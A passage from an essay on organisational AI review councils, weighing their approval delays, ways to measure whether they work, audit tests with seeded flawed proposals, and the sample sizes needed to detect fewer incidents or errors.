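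An agency without a working board can be slow too. In 2024 the SBA had an internal list of 21 AI uses. By March 2025 it had paused or decommissioned all those it had deployed, so that it could check them against new presidential orders and the priorities of new technology chiefs. A functioning board might have cleared the harmless ones within weeks, though frequent changes of leadership would have made that difficult.

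Defenders of councils argue that a slow first decision makes later ones faster. OMB takes this view and tells agencies to streamline approvals for uses that are closely related and carry similar risks. Suppose each department at the retailer needs four weeks to check an agent by itself. The council spends 12 weeks on the first agent of a new design, because it has to settle the limits, the tests and the supplier's contract, but only two weeks on each later agent of that design. Both arrangements take 20 weeks for five agents, so the council saves time only if the retailer builds more than five. For three agents, the council takes four weeks longer.

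It is uncertain whether real councils achieve this. The federal government reported 70% more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024, and the FBI's approvals grew quickly while it had a review board, so governance has not stopped agencies from adopting AI. But better and cheaper models would have increased adoption anyway, and a board can approve more systems by examining each one less closely. To demonstrate success, a council would have to show that later approvals took less time and that the agents it approved quickly caused no more harm than the others.

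### How to tell whether a council works

No single number can show that a council works, because every plausible measure can also mislead:

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals refused, narrowed or withdrawn | Whether the council changes anything | A low share may mean that teams have learned to submit good proposals |
| Time from first submission to decision, including the slowest tenth | Delay | A council can decide faster by checking less |
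| Agents found outside the inventory | Bypass | A low count may mean that nobody searched |
| Share of downgrades that an outside reviewer would reverse | Relabelling | The reviewer may share the business unit's assumptions |
| Decisions that management overruled | Whether the council has real power | A timid council gives management nothing to overrule |
| Losses and wrong decisions per 100,000 agent decisions, by tier | Harm | Better monitoring finds more errors and makes the rate look worse |

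The retailer could address the last problem by having a specialist recheck a random sample of decisions every quarter, using the same method each time. The error rate would then depend less on how many customers complained or how hard staff looked. Felt and Pan want federal standards for reporting AI incidents, which would help agencies compare serious failures. Those reports would still have to include how much each system was used, since ten incidents in a million decisions is a much better record than ten in a thousand.

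A council can also test itself the way the retailer tests its supervisors. An auditor could submit ten realistic proposals over a year, each with one serious flaw, such as a permission the agent doesn't need or test cases that leave out the hardest customers. The auditor would withdraw any approved proposal before IT released it. If the council caught eight of the ten, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the test would be better for spotting a serious problem than for measuring performance precisely. The council would probably learn more from the flaws it missed than from the score.

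Good results on these measures wouldn't prove that the council caused them. That would require a comparison with similar agents that no council reviewed, which is hard to do fairly. The survey that Spink and Davis cite, for example, can't separate the effect of an AI committee from that of a larger governance programme. The federal deadline applied to all the agencies at once, leaving no obvious comparison group.

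Serious incidents are also too rare for one company to tell whether a council reduces them. Suppose 5% of high-risk agents have a serious incident in their first year and a good council would halve that rate. A researcher would need about 900 agents with a council and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The retailer releases 60 high-risk agents a year, and even the federal government, with 445 high-impact uses, has too few.

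Ordinary errors are common enough to study sooner. If departments joined the new system in a random order over a year, the retailer could compare agents' error rates in departments that had joined with those in departments still waiting. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 1% to 0.5%, a specialist would need to recheck about 4,700 decisions in each group, which would take 235 hours per group at three minutes a check. The sample should cover as many agents as possible, because decisions by the same agent tend to share its flaws. The retailer would have to leave its most dangerous agents out of the experiment and review all of them from the start.
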